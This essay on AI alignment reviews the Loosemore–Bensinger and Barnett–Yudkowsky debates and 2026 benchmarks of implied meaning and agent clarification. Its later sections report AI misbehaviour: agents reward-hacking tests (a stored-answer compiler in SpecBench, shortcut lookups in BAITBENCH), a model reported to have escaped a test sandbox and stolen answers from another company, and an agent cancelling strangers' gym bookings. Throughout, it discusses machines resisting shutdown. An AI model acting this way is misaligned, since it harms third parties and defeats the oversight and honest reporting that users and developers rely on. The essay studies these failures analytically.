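### Could a clever machine be so foolish?

Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, objected that many stories about disastrous AI were self-contradictory. In one, programmers ask a superintelligence to make people happy, and it puts everyone on a dopamine drip against their will. Loosemore asked how a machine could outwit every human attempt to switch it off and still fail to see that people should have a say in their own happiness. He thought a machine with such a large gap in its understanding would fail at many other things too.

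In 2013 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, answered this kind of objection with the slogan that the genie knows but doesn't care. He argued that a superintelligence would understand what its makers meant but would still pursue the goals they had programmed. MIRI's researchers compared this to evolution, noting that people use contraceptives even though they know sex evolved because it leads to reproduction.

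Bensinger also considered telling the machine to adopt better goals once it was clever enough to understand them. But somebody would have to program that instruction into an early version that could not yet interpret it. He thought the machine would fail mainly because it did not care what people meant, but he also thought that programming it to fully understand "Be Friendly!" would be at least as hard as programming friendliness directly.

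Loosemore instead imagined a machine that weighs thousands of weak constraints at once, as a neural network does when it interprets a picture. A plan to put people on a dopamine drip would conflict with so much of the machine's knowledge about people that a few errors could not make the plan look good. This safeguard works only if the errors are mostly independent. If 1,000 constraints each failed independently 10% of the time, the chance of more than half failing together would be negligible, but if a single fault in training could disable them all, that chance might be 10%. Critics also pointed out that people disagree, so the constraints would conflict with each other even without errors.

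One participant in the debate noted that the strength of each argument depends largely on the design. Loosemore's objection is strong if the same software interprets "happy" and chooses the plan, while Bensinger's reply is strong if separate parts do these jobs. Chat models are closer to Loosemore's picture because they use one set of weights both to interpret a request and to compose the answer. But a network can represent a value without acting on it, so sharing the weights does not guarantee that what the model represents will guide its behavior.

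### Loading values and filling cauldrons

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the difficulty of giving a machine human goals the value-loading problem. He gave the example of a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness. Programming languages have no term for happiness, and defining it in other human words isn't enough, because the definition must ultimately reduce to mathematical operations and memory addresses.

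Bostrom also thought programmers had to give an AI its values before it was clever enough to understand what they meant, because by then it would probably resist any change to its goals. Writing out the complete goal in code looked hopeless to him, so he called for research on other ways to load values in time.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls a badly chosen objective the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. Midas got exactly what he asked for, so this is another failure to specify the goal. Russell proposes building machines that are unsure what people want and learn it from them.

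MIRI objects to this remedy because the machine may not stay uncertain. In a made-up example, the right choice is worth 1, the wrong one is worth 0, and asking a person subtracts 0.05. A machine that is 60% sure expects 0.6 from acting alone and 0.95 from asking, so it asks. At 99% it expects 0.99 from acting alone, so it stops asking. If it became confident by misinterpreting people's behaviour, nobody will get the chance to correct it. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the point with an AI that is unsure only about people's favourite colour, and plans to fill the universe with paperclips in that colour.

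Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, returned to the sorcerer's apprentice in a talk at Google. Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, used the Disney version, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. He imagined Mickey writing a program that gives the broom a utility function:

$$U = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if the cauldron is full}\\ 0 & \text{if it is empty}\end{cases}$$

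The first problem is that the function leaves out nearly everything else Mickey cares about, such as a dry floor. The second is that the broom maximises its expected score. If it is 99.9% sure the cauldron is full, another bucket might raise that to 99.99%, so it never has a reason to stop. It also has a reason to prevent Mickey from switching it off. Soares thought that "as fictional depictions of AI go, this is pretty realistic".

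In this example, too, the machine has no trouble understanding words. Bensinger later explained that the cauldron example showed how hard it is, even for a small task, to find any ranking of outcomes that a machine could maximise without serious side effects. Yudkowsky had already used the example in a 2016 talk, and the outline in MIRI's *AI Alignment* lists it under agents and their utility functions.

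### Barnett's argument from GPT-4

In October 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that language models should change people's minds about whether AI would obey instructions literally. GPT-4 gave sensible answers to moral questions and generally did what users intended, even when that differed from what they had literally asked for. Barnett claimed that MIRI had treated value specification as a hard problem, and that GPT-4 was well on the way to solving it. He rejected a popular version of the argument, which held that MIRI had wrongly expected AI to misunderstand human values.

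In Barnett's sense, value specification is solved when developers have a function that takes a description of an outcome and returns a reliable score for how good it is. A machine could understand human values perfectly and still not provide such a function, because it might lie about them or stay silent. Developers can, however, ask GPT-4 about an outcome, read its answer and use it to train another system. That system then has to learn to pursue a particular score, which is much easier to specify than everything people care about.

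Barnett supported his reading with MIRI's texts. In 2016 Soares wrote that extracting preferences safely from a model of a human "would be no easy task". Barnett also quoted an article from Arbital, a reference site where Yudkowsky and others explained alignment. According to the article, a function that took a full physical description of the universe and returned the universe's true value would probably solve the whole problem.

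Barnett set the standard at an ordinary person's judgement because the story of the burning building depends on things any ordinary person would want. He thought it more likely than not that a strategy of this kind would work to his satisfaction. But he accepted that developers would still have to make the trained system pursue the score reliably and find ways to supervise work that people could not check themselves.

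### The replies

Yudkowsky replied that getting something into an AI's predictions is different from getting it into its preferences, and that he had always been talking about preferences. He wrote that he had never thought a superintelligence would struggle to predict what people would approve of. He compared the usefulness of good predictions of human judgement for alignment to that of smooth ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine, because neither addressed the main difficulty.

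In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the top of his 2007 essay. He said that people were misrepresenting it as a claim that superintelligent machines would find human values hard to understand or predict. He wrote that the story, which was not about an AI, was meant to show that human values contain a lot of information. This affects how much one has to get an AI to want.

Barnett answered that he had never said MIRI made the claim that the note denies. He argued that if complexity matters because it makes the target hard to hit, then a working function that already contains the complexity should make the target easier to hit. Yudkowsky responded that a function always has to exist somewhere in the physical world. If the score comes from a person pressing a button, the most reliable way for a powerful AI to raise its score may be to drug the person or seize the button. Barnett was more hopeful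 that supervisors could stay in control, because judging work is usually easier than producing it, and simpler tools could help them.

Another critic pointed out that a program could also telephone a random person and ask what is good. That instruction is as short as "ask GPT-4", but nobody thinks it solves alignment. Barnett's defenders called the comparison unfair because a person on the telephone is slow and knows little of the background, while a language model could check every step of a plan using all the relevant information. They added that later systems could build on the same learned concepts without consulting an outside source.

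Soares said that his work on value learning had always been about making a machine pursue what is valuable. The summary of the paper that Barnett quoted supports him, because it warns that a machine that understood its designers' intentions would not necessarily act on them. Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to reach GPT-4's level of language so early.

Writers from Wiener to Soares worried about the difficulty of writing down a goal, as well as about whether machines would care what people meant. But none of their main examples depends on a machine misunderstanding English. Language models mainly changed the order of events. Bostrom and Bensinger both thought that programmers would have to solve the problem of a machine's goals before it could easily understand what they meant. A language model instead learns human concepts in pretraining, before anyone trains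 it to behave as an assistant.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Separating four things a model might do makes the dispute easier to follow. The table applies each to the burning building.

| Claim | In the burning building |
|---|---|
| The model predicts human judgements | It expects people to object to blowing up the building |
| It reports them usably | When someone asks it to rate that plan, it gives a low score |
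| It acts on them | When someone asks it to get the mother out, it looks for a safe way |
| Its judgements hold up under hard optimisation | Even a very powerful search finds no plan that kills her and still gets a high score |

**Prediction** is not in dispute. All sides expected a sufficiently capable AI to manage it, and current models do it well for common questions.

**Usable reports** are Barnett's main subject, and he is largely right about ordinary cases. Developers use models to judge other models' replies. But the reports are less stable than the output of a single function would be. The tests described earlier showed that a model may rank two outcomes differently in a school essay and in a Reddit post, or when it is allowed to answer "it depends". A developer who wants one score per outcome has to choose which ranking to use.

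A model can know what people value without caring enough to act on it. Bensinger argued that reality corrects false beliefs but not bad preferences. A model that is wrong about chemistry will make errors that show up elsewhere, but a model that cares little about people can still be an excellent chemist. His critics answered that developers decide what training rewards, so if half the training examples reward good behaviour, training penalises bad preferences just as it penalises false beliefs.

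Bensinger responded that training rewards depend only on behaviour. Suppose one AI wants what its developers want, while another wants to calculate digits of pi and believes that pleasing its developers will help. If they behave identically in training, they get identical rewards, so training cannot favour the first over the second. This is correct, but it does not show that the second kind is likely. The evidence that assistants largely inherit their characters from human writing makes familiar motives more probable, without ruling out others.

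Hard optimisation raises a different problem that would remain even if a model sincerely tried to satisfy the judge. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, one participant asks why a slightly inaccurate reward model should cause a catastrophe rather than a small loss of value where it is wrong. The answer depends on how large the reward model's worst errors are and how hard the system searches.

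The formula for reward training has the same form as the Outcome Pump's. It multiplies an answer's original probability by $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the reward and a smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimisation. Suppose a model would propose some disastrous plan one time in a million, and the judge mistakenly scores that plan 2 points above every safe one. With $\beta = 1$, training multiplies the plan's weight by $e^2 \approx 7.4$, and it remains extremely rare. With the same judge and the same mistake but $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, and the model proposes the disastrous plan 99.8% of the time.

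Unlike the Outcome Pump, which starts from everything that could physically happen, a language model starts from probabilities learned from human text, in which people rarely try to rescue their mothers by blowing up buildings. Gentle optimisation keeps most of this protection against destructive plans, but very strong optimisation overrides it. A training run might never come across a one-in-a-million plan, so the ideal formula overstates the danger for ordinary training. A system that deliberately searched for high-scoring plans would be more likely to find one.

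GPT-4's good answers are therefore strong evidence that models can give usable reports of human judgements, and some evidence that they act on those judgements. The answers provide little evidence about hard optimisation, which is part of what makes the Outcome Pump and Mickey's broom dangerous.

### Two meanings of "human values"

The two sides also often mean different things by "human values". One meaning is what people say when asked what is good or what they would do. GPT-4 can report values in this sense fairly well, and so can a randomly chosen person.

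In the other sense, they are what people would want if they knew more and had thought everything through. Yudkowsky called this coherent extrapolated volition. Surveys can't measure it, because working it out might take arguments and concepts that no one has thought of yet. Some people doubt that there is a definite answer.

Let $M(x)$ be a model's score for an outcome, $H(x)$ the score people would give it now, and $V(x)$ the score they would give after full reflection. The model's error by the second standard is

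$$M(x) - V(x) = \big[M(x) - H(x)\big] + \big[H(x) - V(x)\big]$$

More human ratings can shrink the first bracket but not the second. For example, a model trained only on texts from a society that accepted slavery could predict the writers' judgements perfectly, which would make the first bracket zero, and still approve of slavery, which would make the second very large.

Soares proposed a test in which developers would train a model only on text from before 1990, or otherwise leave out everything written by people who work on this problem, and then ask it what superintelligent machines should do. He did not expect the multimodal models of the time to give an indirect answer, such as having the machine work out what people would want on reflection. He considered the test only loosely related to the ability that matters, but it would at least distinguish repeating what people have written about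 values from working out something new.

The appropriate standard depends on what the machine is for. Barnett argued that an AI with a limited task, such as curing a disease without causing serious harm, needs only a good grasp of what people ordinarily object to. MIRI had itself suggested building such limited systems first. An AI that reshaped the world permanently, without accepting correction, would need the second kind of values, because mistakes in present-day opinion would become permanent too.

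This explains only part of the disagreement. Yudkowsky has said that when he calls alignment difficult, he means that current techniques cannot reliably produce a superintelligence that leaves humanity alive, not that they fall short of ideal values. Nearly everyone already wants humanity to survive, so the obstacle is making the machine pursue that goal, not finding out what people would want.

### Is alignment now tractable?

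By 2026 some people went further than Barnett and claimed that language models had made alignment as a whole tractable, though not solved. They divided the problem into four parts: choosing values, loading them into the machine, protecting them from being overwritten, and applying them well in every situation. They saw the clearest progress in loading. In 2022, OpenAI found that people preferred answers from an instruction-trained model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Anthropic then showed that developers could steer training with a short list of principles in plain English.

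One of their examples is a child who asks a chatbot how to find the farm where the family dog went to live. A machine that took the question literally would give directions or explain that the dog is probably dead. The chatbot inferred what the parents had meant by the story and suggested that the child ask them. Bostrom's account of programming languages suggested no easy way to make a computer do this.

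"Loaded" may also be too strong a word, because the example shows suitable behaviour in an ordinary situation, which a model could produce for various reasons. People who make the broader claim accept that deliberate tricks still get round models' safeguards, and that short conversations are the easiest case because the model has to keep to its values only until the conversation ends. They also accept that somebody has to choose the values. People can now write "be fair" in a set of principles in plain English, but they still have to decide whose idea of fairness the model should apply.

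In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training will give AIs a complicated mix of strange drives that happen to produce good behaviour during training and later lead to disaster. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join Anthropic, wrote an essay on the book in which he doubts that the drives have to be so strange. He argues that evolution could not make people care about spreading their genes as such, because early humans had no concept of genes. Language models have concepts such as honesty and helpfulness very early, so those concepts are more likely to shape what the models come to pursue.

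Carlsmith adds that good behaviour in unfamiliar situations should count as evidence if bad behaviour does. Most of the misbehaviour researchers have found so far also has recognisable aims, such as finishing a task or protecting some value the model was trained to have. But he finds some models' written reasoning eerie and thinks it quite plausible that their motives would look alien if people understood them properly.

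His main argument would hold even if the motives were not human. He grants that a machine with slightly wrong long-term goals could create a nearly worthless world if it pursued them hard enough. He therefore argues that developers should avoid building a machine that anyone would have to trust that much, and should aim instead for one that follows instructions safely, because that goal leaves more room for error. An image classifier can be reliable enough to use even though it makes mistakes no person would make. In the same way, an assistant with odd motives could be safe if it refused to deceive people or seize power in the situations it actually encountered.

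Such a machine would check whether each action follows its instructions. It would not try to maximise future instruction-following, a goal that would give it a reason to resist being switched off. If Mickey's broom worked this way, it would stop when he told it to, even if the cauldron were only half full.

Carlsmith himself discusses the most serious objection. People will want some AIs to pursue difficult long-term goals, and any rule against harmful methods makes those goals harder to achieve. A capable system may look for the closest method that the rules do not forbid, just as the Outcome Pump found an open window once the user had forbidden explosions. Carlsmith hopes to limit this by restricting what AIs can do as well as what they are motivated to do, and by using early systems to help make later ones safe. He still calls it extremely dangerous to depend on the motives of machines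 smarter than people if those motives are alien.

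## Do current models do what is said or what is meant?

A machine that follows instructions has to work out what each one means, which depends on more than the words. In their 1987 book on AI, Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores give the example of someone who asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator, is told that there is, and can't find it because the water is in the cells of an eggplant.

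The answer was true, but nearly everyone who asks this question wants a drink. Linguists use the word pragmatics for the way people get from the words and the situation to what the speaker meant. The inference resembles the one that pretraining rewards:

$$P(\text{intent} \mid \text{words, situation}) \propto P(\text{words} \mid \text{intent})\,P(\text{intent} \mid \text{situation})$$

Suppose 98% of the people who might ask in a kitchen are thirsty and 2% are worried about damp, and the worried ones say "water" half as often as the thirsty ones. The chance that the speaker wants a drink is then 99%. In an archive that keeps old film in a refrigerator, 10% might be thirsty and 90% worried about damp, and the chance that someone asking the same question wants a drink would be only 18%.

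In their July 2026 essay *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"*, security expert Bruce Schneier and computer scientist Barath Raghavan repeat the refrigerator exchange. They argue that more careful wording cannot remove the problem, because nobody can list every exception. People manage because a reasonable listener guesses well or knows when to ask.

### Tests of implied meaning

Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, tested eight models on irony, jokes, hints and other indirect language in English and Chinese. The hardest questions used scenes from two television comedies, *The Big Bang Theory* and the Chinese series *My Own Swordsman*. The model had to choose what a speaker meant or which line completed the joke. Ten native speakers of each language answered the same questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in English for the native speakers and four of the models.

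| | Humour | Irony | Hints that break a conversational rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66 | 85 | 79 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78 | 95 | 87 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62 | 85 | 65 |
| Qwen3 32B | 50 | 50 | 52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27 | 48 | 47 |

In Chinese, Gemini again beat the native speakers on humour and irony and roughly matched them on hints. The comparison included only ten people per language, and Cao and colleagues switched off or minimised the models' built-in reasoning, which may have lowered some models' scores. Still, at least one current model interprets this kind of scene about as well as people do, while several open models do much worse.

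Every model did worse on the television scenes than on short scenarios that researchers had written for the purpose. Over all the tasks, the American models' average fell from 66% in English to 56% in Chinese, while the Chinese models' average rose from 67% to 71%. This would fit with models learning the conventions of indirect speech from their training text, though the two groups also differ in other ways.

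When models were wrong, they took the words literally more often than people did. For irony in Chinese, 76% of the models' errors were literal readings, compared with 15% of people's, although the people made only about 20 errors in total. In English the gap was much smaller, at 54% and 45%. Cao and colleagues suggest that models choose the literal option because it shares so many words with the original remark. Prompting the models to consider the speaker's state of mind reduced the literal share of their errors but increased the share of other misinterpretations.

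*Implicature in Interaction* (2025) found that GPT-4o's interpretations of implied meaning were close to people's, while smaller models were less reliable. In *DRInQ*, Arai and Ren (2026) made the task harder by keeping a question's wording fixed and changing the situation around it. Leading models could write plausible situations in which the question implied something, but they often missed the implication when reading such situations.

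### Requirements that nobody mentions

People also leave out requirements that seem too obvious to state. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, gave 16 models 205 requests with such omissions on a simulated iPhone. In one, the user wants to connect a colleague's AirPods so they can each listen to a podcast through one earbud. Connecting the AirPods does what the user asked, but each listener would hear only one stereo channel, and the phone's settings also send most of the sound to the right. A good agent checks the settings, combines the channels and centres the balance.

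GPT-5.2 Pro did best. It met every requirement in 48.3% of the scenarios, and it met 72.7% of the individual requirements overall. Newer models were not always better. GPT-5.1 passed 20.5% of the scenarios, compared with 44.9% for its predecessor, GPT-5. Agents often failed partially because they acted without first checking things like the calendar or the connected devices.

The percentages are weak evidence of how often agents fail in daily use. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed, and they did not measure how well people would do on the same scenarios. The agents also could not ask the user questions.

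### Knowing when to ask

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents ask questions when they should. It used 300 database and software tasks, with three to five necessary facts removed or made unclear in each. One request was to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick". The agent could question a simulated colleague, who answered only questions about the missing or unclear facts. The table shows, for three of the models tested, the share of tasks solved within three attempts.

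| Model | Databases, all facts given | Databases, agent has to ask | Software, all facts given | Software, agent has to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 69% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 85% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 67% | 1% |

Trinh and colleagues scored the questions themselves by combining precision $P$, the share of questions that concerned a real gap, with recall $R$, the share of gaps that the agent's questions resolved:

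$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

An agent that resolves 80% of the gaps by asking 50 questions, only 8% of them relevant, scores 14.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 57.5% on databases. GPT-5.4 scored 32.1% there, mainly because it rarely asked questions and filled the gaps with assumptions.

The drop in solved tasks makes the agents' judgement look worse than it is, because one unresolved gap is enough to fail a task. Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in the database tasks. At that rate, an agent facing a task with four independent gaps would resolve all four in about 14% of attempts.

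Asking a list of questions at the start would not solve the problem either. When Opus 4.6 had the task description but could not look at the database, it resolved only 11% of the gaps, because most of them become visible only after the work has begun.

When agents are forced to ask more questions, some of the questions are of little use. In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), agents had to ask about ten questions before writing a database query. On average, 4.8 of the questions matched a known ambiguity, 2.9 did not matter and 1.8 were ones the user could not answer. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), agents' performance on software tasks often levelled off or fell as they asked more questions.

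Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompting alone made models ask every time or ask too vaguely to get the missing fact. They therefore trained a model with a reward for useful replies. If $y^*$ is the correct final answer, a question earns

$$G = \log P(y^* \mid \text{request, user's reply}) - \log P(y^* \mid \text{request})$$

The reward for a question is 1.39 if the reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 20% to 80%, and 0 if the reply doesn't change it. A second reward teaches the model when to ask. Trinh and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, on a model with 32 billion weights. After training, the model asked better questions and solved more tasks, and the improvement carried over between databases and software. Models' poor judgement about when to ask therefore seems to result partly from what developers have rewarded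 so far.

### More literal or less?

The laboratories' guides for developers describe different trends. In 2025, Anthropic wrote that it had trained the Claude 4 models to follow instructions more precisely than earlier models, and that customers who liked how the older models went beyond the request might have to ask for that behavior. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8*, that model interprets prompts literally, especially at low effort settings. It does not extend an instruction from one item to the next or infer requests the user did not make.

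OpenAI, by contrast, described GPT-5.6 as better at inferring a user's underlying goal from context. Its current flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, is more hesitant when the user's intent is unclear. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* warns developers that the model may then propose a next step and wait for approval, and suggests telling it to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and state them.

When Claude takes a request literally, it does too little, unlike the genies of old stories or Mickey's broom, which did far too much. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* warns that a user who asks Claude to "suggest some changes" may get only suggestions when they wanted Claude to make the changes. Anthropic presents Opus 4.8's literalness as an advantage for companies whose software depends on predictable output.

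Following instructions literally can also make a better model look worse. In an invented example, a program has ten bugs, three of them serious, and the user asks for "only high-severity issues". An older model finds six bugs and reports them all. Opus 4.8 finds nine but reports only the three serious ones, so a test that counts reported bugs gives it 30% and the older model 60%. Anthropic describes this pattern and recommends asking for every bug and sorting them afterwards.

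The newer Claude models need fewer instructions. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company removed over 80% of the standing instructions in its coding tool for Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. But Anthropic cautions that Fable 5 may do more than a task needs at high effort. When information is missing, the model acts on its best guess about what the user wants. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* describes the user's ability to clear up such unknowns as the main limit on the quality of the model's work.

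All this advice comes from companies writing about their own products, and most of it isn't backed by measurements. It does show that how literally a model interprets a request depends on the model, its effort setting and the developer's standing instructions. For example, Anthropic supplies two ready-made instructions for developers, one to make Claude act when intent is unclear and one to make it hold back.

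### Satisfying the request and defeating its purpose

An agent can also produce the result its user measures without producing anything useful, which researchers call reward hacking. In *SpecBench* (2026), an agent that had to write a compiler for the programming language C ran the public test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. The resulting program passed 97% of the public tests and none of the hidden ones.

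A gap between an agent's scores on visible and hidden tests does not always mean that the agent cheated. Other agents in the same study built a database whose features worked separately but failed in combination. That is ordinary bad engineering, but someone who saw only the scores couldn't tell it from the table of stored answers.

Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, planted shortcuts in small prediction tasks and told agents to get the best score they could. In one task, each row of data comes from some source, such as a device, and the number to predict is

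$$y = \beta^\top x + b_e + \text{noise}$$

The first term depends on 50 measurements $x$, and a model can legitimately learn it. The second, $b_e$, is an arbitrary offset for device $e$. Since the same devices appear in the training data and the public test, an agent can score very well by looking up each device's average. This doesn't work for new devices, so a hidden test that uses them exposes the trick.

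Seven agents from early 2026 hacked the score in 57.1% of runs overall. The rate was 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6, 50.0% for GPT-5.4 and 20.8% for Kimi K2.5, although Kimi logged no experiments in more than half of its runs. Agents hacked the score in 82.5% of runs on the device task, but in 16.3% on a task with nothing to learn, where the honest result was chance performance.

Some of the agents may not have known that the lookup was unwelcome. Averaging by group is a normal technique in data analysis, and the sample log in the agents' instructions lists it as something to try. The other half of the experiment is therefore more informative, because the prompt in those runs explicitly warned against exploiting leaked data, duplicates and overlapping sources. The average rate fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 51.1% to 59.4%.

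Similar things have happened outside research benchmarks. Raghavan and Schneier (2026), in *AIs as Modern Genies*, recount that in July 2026 OpenAI gave an unreleased model a hacking test in an isolated environment. The model got out onto the internet and broke into another company to steal the answers. A commenter on Schneier's blog pointed out that OpenAI had left off the safeguards it uses for released models to measure hacking ability. The case is therefore better evidence of what such a model can do than of what a customer's assistant would do.

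The second case, reported in August, is closer to everyday use. An agent got its user into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations.

### The Genie coefficient

Schneier and Raghavan want a benchmark, the Genie coefficient, for failures of this kind. It would measure the gap between what an agent did and what a reasonable person would have taken the user's request to mean.

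They distinguish two kinds of failure. A "Dionysus" genie, named after the god who granted Midas's wish, misreads the request, as when an agent buys a coffee plantation for someone who wanted a cup of coffee. A "golem" genie, named after the clay guardian of Prague, does the right task but harms other people in the process. Examples are the gym agent and an agent that buys a concert ticket by posing as millions of buyers, crowding out everyone else in the queue. A single task can involve both failures. Neither category includes ordinary mistakes, such as fetching the wrong quarter's figures, or attacks in which an outsider tricks the agent.

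Schneier and Raghavan designed their scoring rules to block easy ways for an agent to look good. Testers would score the two failures separately and together, and judge an agent by its worst behaviour. They would also report how much useful work it did, because an agent that refuses everything, or keeps asking questions, would otherwise get a perfect score. Some tasks would have no honest solution, to tempt agents to cut corners.

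Each failure would be weighted by the harm it causes. Suppose that in 1,000 tasks, one agent fails 20 times in trivial ways, each with a harm of 1, while another fails once by deleting a database, with a harm of 500. The second agent fails one-twentieth as often but does 25 times as much harm. Schneier and Raghavan give no formula, and somebody would have to choose the weights.

They would also test each model inside several harnesses, the software that gives an agent its tools and permissions. The evidence on how much the harness matters is mixed. In *AM-Bench* (2026), a study of agents with incomplete instructions, how often agents asked for information varied about twice as much between harnesses as between models. But when Prasad and colleagues moved two of their agents to a different harness, the rate of reward hacking did not change significantly.

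EHO Musings' *The Genie Problem* (2026) disputes that anything is missing, on the grounds that people have been trying to measure intent since ChatGPT appeared. That is fair, since *Implicit Intelligence* tests for unstated requirements and *BAITBENCH* tests for unwanted shortcuts, but neither combines the two kinds of failure in one score weighted by harm.

Readers of Schneier's blog raised other objections. The essay proposes that users should be responsible for the plain intent of their requests, and that an agent acting against that intent should count as the AI's misbehaviour. One reader replied that people who choose an unreliable tool remain responsible for the result, like a company that builds a bridge with bad steel. Another expected lawyers to fight over the definition of "reasonable meaning". The essay acknowledges that people misunderstand each other more when their age and culture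 differ, so the score would depend on whose judgement the testers used.

A third reader thought it reckless to tempt capable agents inside a copy of a real system, since OpenAI's model had just escaped from a test environment. Another expected agents to recognise when they were being tested. This last objection matters most for interpreting the score, because an agent that behaves well only in tests would still score well. *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* (Schneier on Security, 2026) presents the coefficient as a way to track progress and predicts that agents will get better at avoiding genie-like behaviour.

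### Three causes of one bad booking

The Genie coefficient would show that an agent failed, but not why. For example, given a request like the one in the gym case, "Get me into the six o'clock class," an agent might cancel a stranger's reservation because the class is full.

The model may have misread the request as permission to use any means. It may have lacked context, for instance because the booking system showed reservation numbers without any sign that they belonged to people. Or it may have correctly inferred that the user would object, but cancelled the reservation anyway because its training had rewarded completed bookings. Each explanation predicts different results if researchers repeat the task with small changes.

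| Change | Misread the intent | Lacked context | Trained to score anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the agent whether the user would approve of cancelling a stranger's place | It answers yes | It answers no | It answers no |
| Show that the reservations belong to other members | It still cancels one | It stops | It still cancels one |
| Add "Leave other people's places alone" | It stops | It may still cancel one by mistake | It may still cancel one |

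The best evidence that missing context matters comes from Trinh and colleagues, because the same models solved most of the tasks once they had all the facts. However, *AM-Bench* estimates that clarifying an unclear goal would do little to stop agents from breaking constraints, though it would raise their success by about 15 percentage points.

The strongest evidence for the third cause is that the explicit warning in *BAITBENCH* had little effect. In runs that both judges classed as reward hacking, six of the seven agents showed awareness of the shortcut or doubts about the method at least 88% of the time, so failure to notice does not fully explain the hacking. Asking agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it did not help either. They hacked 56.3% of those runs, compared with 55.6% without the request.

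An agent can notice a shortcut without knowing that the user would object to it. DeepSeek V4 Pro presented the shortcut as a successful strategy in 77.9% of its hacked runs and questioned its validity in only 1.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned it in 34.7% of its hacked runs, and those runs are much better evidence that an agent saw the conflict and submitted the result anyway. Even then, the prompt demanded both the best possible score and a valid method, so the agent may have put one instruction above the other.

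Whether training in particular is to blame depends on what it rewards. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) points out that a reward based only on whether the final program passes its tests also rewards an agent for altering the tests or finding the original fix online. After the developers had closed many of these loopholes, attempts that tailored the program to the visible tests succeeded 51.6% of the time, about 8 points below the overall rate. This shortcut was no longer associated with success, although the lower rate may also reflect agents using it more often on hard tasks.

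Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of the same booking agent. They would reward one for every completed booking and the other only for bookings made without cancelling other people's reservations. If both copies could state equally well what the user wanted, but the first cancelled more reservations, the difference in reward would be the cause. Researchers should not rely on the agent's written reasoning to find the cause, because Claude's reasoning showed no clear sign of the "desperate" vector that made it cheat more often.
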